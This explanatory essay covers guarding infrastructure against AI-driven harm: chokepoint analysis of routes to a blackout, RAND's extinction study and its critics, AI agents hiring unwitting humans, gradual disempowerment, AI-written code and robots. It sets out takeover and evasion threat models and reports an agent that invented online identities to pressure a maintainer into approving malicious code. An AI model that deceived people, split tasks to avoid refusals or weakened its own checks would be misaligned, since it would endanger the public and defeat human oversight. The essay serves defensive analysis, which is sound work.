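A planner can describe each route to a harm as the set of systems and people it needs. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the routes and G is the set of guarded systems, the condition that every route must pass through a guarded point becomes

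G ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i.

Suppose the harm is a blackout that starts when somebody opens the breakers at one substation.

| Route | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The AI agent's switching tool | Supervisory system, substation controller, breaker |
| The supplier's maintenance connection | Remote link, substation controller, breaker |
| A forged work order | Technician, hand control, breaker |

The company guards the supervisory system, where an engineer approves each command, and the remote link, which staff keep unplugged except during repairs. But a technician who receives a convincing forged order will still drive out and open the breaker by hand. The company could guard this third route by requiring technicians to confirm every order with the control room, on a number they already have.

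Suppose each of the three guards stops 99 per cent of attempts, and an AI system tries every route once. Its chance of success is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3 per cent. Without the third guard, it succeeds whenever the technician believes the order, and a second engineer in the control room would not prevent this.

The selector switch in the substation is a better place for a safeguard than the breaker, even though the breaker is on every route. The breaker has to open within a fraction of a second when a line develops a fault, which leaves no time for anyone to approve it. Turning the selector switch to "local" blocks both remote routes at once, but the company then has to send someone to the substation for every operation.

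All of this assumes that the planner has listed every route, but nobody can prove that a list is complete. Three researchers at RAND have tried to write such a list for the worst harm imaginable.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

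The researchers examined three threats that people commonly regard as existential and found nuclear war the least likely to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, they could not irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The researchers expect some people would survive.

The researchers found pathogens harder to dismiss as an extinction risk. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. They think a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They could not determine whether extinction by this route is likely, and did not rule it out.

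The third threat was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, would be enough to make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's finding that this is "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The report adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

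In every scenario the AI would need the same four things.

| What the AI would need | What this depends on |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | The AI's tendencies, or somebody's instructions |
| Control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants | Human-built systems |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection | Human cooperation |
| The ability to keep going without human maintainers | Both, since people built the power stations and chips and also repair them |

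The researchers conclude that an AI without all four would fail, and that getting all four would be immensely hard, though someone might build such a system, perhaps unintentionally. Multiplying the chances of meeting each requirement tells us very little, because the requirements are probably linked. An AI that can secretly run chemical plants, for example, is probably good at deceiving people too. If each requirement had a 10 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be 1 in 10,000 if they were independent, but 1 in 10 if they always came together.

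Vermeer's recommendations include fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent gases and better surveillance for pandemics. The first two limit the materials available for an attack, so they would work against a human attacker as well as an AI. Vermeer also opposes shutting down AI development, because people care a great deal about its benefits. That is a judgement about what risk is worth taking, which the calculations about ash and gases don't settle.

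### Routes nobody has thought of, and harms short of extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the researchers gave no reason why a future AI should keep to these three fields. It described their attempt to predict the plans of something much smarter than themselves as "not exactly a confidence-inspiring methodology".

A commenter answered that even a superhuman AI would have only a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a route that RAND had missed. The request is fair, but a chess beginner can't name the move that will beat them either, so failing to produce an example is weak evidence that no such route exists.

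The better reply is that the four requirements are more general than the three scenarios. An unforeseen route would still need energy, equipment and someone or something to operate the equipment. Guarding these shared needs, such as power supplies and large numbers of chips, may block routes that nobody has listed. Some routes may still get through, because a clever enough plan might need very little of what is guarded.

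The Observatory's second, stronger objection is that people who seize power rarely kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI that gained control in this way could then take its time over anything else it wanted to do.

The commenter objected that this changes the question, since RAND had deliberately studied extinction and never claimed that lesser disasters were acceptable. That defends the report, but it doesn't help anyone who has to decide what to guard. The Rotterdam comparison is weak for a different reason. Germany already had an army in the Netherlands that could enforce the surrender and threaten the next city, and Dutch officials kept much of the administration running afterwards. An AI that threatened a city would also need its orders carried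 out on the ground.

Still, an AI would need to control much less to coerce people than to wipe them out. Irradiating the world's farmland would take more warheads than exist, but control of one city's water supply might be enough to extract a concession. There are thousands of such systems, and most are much less well guarded than a warhead.

### People who are hired, deceived or willing

A person can do by hand what a guard stops software from doing. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people for physical tasks. According to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), attackers used to recruit helpers through dark-web forums, encrypted messages or personal contacts, which limited how many they could find and how fast. An agent that can hire people through a program avoids most of those limits.

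Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that the site has carried more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that the beer was running low and paid someone to bring more. That errand was harmless, but a worker on a harmful one might not notice anything odd either. If one person buys a part, another delivers it and a third plugs it in, none of them learns enough about the task to have a reason to refuse.

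Hiring also changes the arithmetic of persuasion. To open a threshold lock, an AI has to win over several particular people. To get a box moved, it can ask anyone. If each person accepts a suspicious job with probability a, the chance that at least one of n people accepts is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If a, the chance that any one person agrees, is only 1 per cent, asking 300 people gives a 95 per cent chance that at least one agrees. It also produces nearly 300 refusals, and anyone who refuses could raise a warning if they knew where to report the request. The marketplace is therefore a useful place for safeguards. It could require a named person to answer for every agent, and look for connections between jobs that seem harmless separately. But an AI could then move to a less careful marketplace or send emails instead.

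An AI can get people to help it by deceiving them instead of paying them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in its *Incident Report* (2026) that agents in a cyber test had acted against real people and organisations. Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes AISI's account of an agent that invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused, but the safeguard was one person's judgment, and in some experiments AI is already more persuasive than expert humans.

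People who willingly help an AI are the hardest to stop, because there is no lie to expose. A criminal might lend an AI a bank account for a share of the money, and a government might give an AI control of its missiles in the hope of winning a war. Both could supply genuine passwords and keys.

### One careless firm or state

A limit that works only if every organisation keeps it is as fragile as a refusal that works only if every supplier joins it. If each of 20 organisations independently has a 5 per cent chance of abandoning the limit, the chance that all of them keep it is only about 36 per cent.

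How much one lapse matters depends on how far the harm can spread. If one of 20 electricity companies gives an AI full control without any physical limits, its own customers bear most of the risk. If one of 20 developers lets thieves copy the weights of a dangerous model, the other 19 developers' precautions don't protect anyone from that model. An automated nuclear launch system in one country also endangers people in all the others. An agreement to prevent such widespread harm is worth much more if its members can also restrain careless outsiders, for example by refusing to sell them chips.

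Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies which keep strict human oversight will probably fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI, perhaps until they can't compete at all. States face the same pressure in defence and economic planning. A careless competitor can therefore undo a limit either by causing the harm it was meant to prevent or by making it too hard for others to keep the limit and still compete.

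### How sensible decisions add up

An electricity company might let an AI system draft its switching plans. The plans are good, so the company lets the system schedule repairs, then order spare parts, and later prepare answers to the regulator's questions. Each step saves money, and a manager who opposed one would struggle to explain why. Ten years later the manager can still overrule any decision, but the system supplies the data, the alternatives and their estimated costs, and the engineers who could have drawn up a different plan have left or lost the skill.

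An increase in the amount of work has a similar effect. A manager who can examine 50 decisions a day can check every decision in a company that makes 50. If AI allows the company to make 5,000 a day, the manager can check only 1 per cent of them, even though the manager's formal authority hasn't changed.

Chokepoints are poorly suited to preventing a gradual transfer of control to AI, because people use them at a definite moment, such as a launch order or an alarm, and a gradual transfer may never produce one. A company could create such a moment by making every delegation to AI expire after a year, as a chip licence does, and requiring the board to consider all the renewals together. The board would then at least see how much the company had delegated in total. This review would fail if the board asked the AI system which delegations to renew and approved its list.

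### The argument about gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't function without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. In the United States, workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them.

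If AI does the work more cheaply, people earn less in wages and have less power as customers. Governments would collect most of their taxes from AI profits, so they would have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens' consent.

The paper's point about soldiers and police is the most relevant to guarding. A government that needs people to enforce its orders has to worry that they will refuse. Their ability to refuse is a safeguard that exists wherever people do the work, though no engineer designed it. Petrov's doubts about the satellite alarm are one example of its value. Automating the work removes this safeguard, even if every machine does exactly as it is told.

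In the milder of two outcomes the paper describes, people may be richer than ever and still hold elections, but politicians rely on AI to tell them what to legislate, how to write it and what existing law means. In the worse one, AI outbids people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Either could happen without anyone planning it. Making individual AI systems obedient would not be enough to prevent these outcomes, because each system could follow its instructions while their combined effect drifts away from what people want.

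Governments could tax AI profits and share the money with citizens, but Kulveit and colleagues think this could shift the problem instead of solving it. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer need their taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, finds that such accounts assume technology will advance without interruption while humans gradually lose power. The criticism matters because people would have years to react. Workers who are losing their jobs could still vote and strike for much of that time, and governments have restricted profitable technologies before. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies would spend their growing wealth on influencing those same governments and public opinion. The tobacco industry did this for decades, although many countries eventually restricted smoking.

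Norway also weakens the comparison with oil states. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that people build early may survive a change in where the government's money comes from. Retired people are another counterexample, because governments court their votes although most of them no longer work. But retirees live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and police, so neither case shows what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

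I therefore think the argument describes the pressure well but is weak as a forecast of where it leads. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The paper does suggest ways to detect it, such as tracking AI's share of national income, how much AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI mostly makes. A government could start collecting these figures now at little cost.

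Gradual change could also end suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken a society until one critical event triggers a catastrophe. Because no single system causes the catastrophe, much of the protection has to come from managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can still meet their basic needs.

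### Who builds the infrastructure when AI writes the code?

Within infrastructure, the transfer of control to AI is easiest to measure in software. AI generated 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by the autumn of 2025 and 75 per cent in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Human engineers review this code. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic put Claude's share of its merged code at 80 per cent in May 2026.

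Writing code is only part of AI research and development. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of that work, but it also finds that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a significant factor in the laboratory's recent progress (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*). His remarks are consistent with the October finding if AI speeds up some steps while others limit overall progress, but he also has commercial reasons to make the progress sound impressive. At Anthropic, the evaluator METR estimated that one year's improvement on benchmarks would previously have taken two, and attributed 80 per cent of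 the acceleration to AI help with coding. METR stressed that this was very uncertain, and Anthropic removed the most useful evidence from the published version.

Outside the laboratories, people still limit what AI can deliver. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. In a standard economic model with equal weights, this gives

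Y = (½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is output, A is AI effort and H is human effort, all starting at 1. If A doubles while H stays the same, output rises by 21 per cent. If A grows without limit, output still rises by only 26 per cent.

This suggests that people remain essential for now. It also shows why a company would want to change that. Once AI effort is plentiful, the remaining human steps limit output, and some of those steps are reviews and approvals that serve as safeguards.

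Older infrastructure will stay human-written for longer. If a company replaces a share r of its code each year and AI writes a share w of the new code, the AI-written share after n years is

w · (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ).

If AI writes 75 per cent of replacement code and a fifth of a system's code is replaced each year, about half the code is AI-written after five years. For equipment such as grid controllers, where only 5 per cent of the code might be replaced each year, the AI-written share after five years is about 17 per cent.

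Who writes the code matters most for the guards. If an AI system writes the program that checks its own commands, a mistake or a deliberate weakness could open every route through that check. Reviewers may not find the flaw by reading the source code. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a chip, can insert a back door that appears nowhere in the source code. Owners can reduce the danger with machine-checked proofs and tools from independent suppliers. They can also keep some guards that contain no code, like the relief valve.

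### What robots would change

AI still needs people to replace a failed transformer or repair a cooling pump. In its extinction study, RAND relies on this dependence to predict that the infrastructure AI runs on "would almost certainly shut down" if most people died in a pandemic. Generally capable robots would weaken this protection and reduce the AI's need to persuade anyone to help.

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that a single software update could put millions of robots, including cars, drones, household machines and humanoids, under an attacker's control. A flaw shared by many robot models could let an intruder take over all of them at once, whereas someone recruiting people has to persuade each person separately.

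Robots could also make it harder to recover from an attack. If they had already taken over repair work, too few trained people might be left to restore services, and operators would have reason to distrust the robots. A company that plans to operate by hand in an emergency should therefore check who does its repairs as well as who staffs its control room.

Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about robots that combine high mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing to run advanced AI. The onboard computing makes them harder to switch off. People can stop a robot that depends on a distant data centre by cutting its connection, but one that carries its own model will keep going until its battery runs out, or longer if it can recharge itself.

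Their preferred remedy is to build safety in from the start, favour specialised designs, require set levels of security and ban the most dangerous combinations. A machine that can only service one kind of pump is little use for anything else, whoever controls it. But a factory owner may prefer one versatile robot to ten specialised ones, and Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that most restrictions, if not all, would harm competitiveness. They want governments to set up institutions to manage this trade-off before the robots arrive, because afterwards it will probably be too late.
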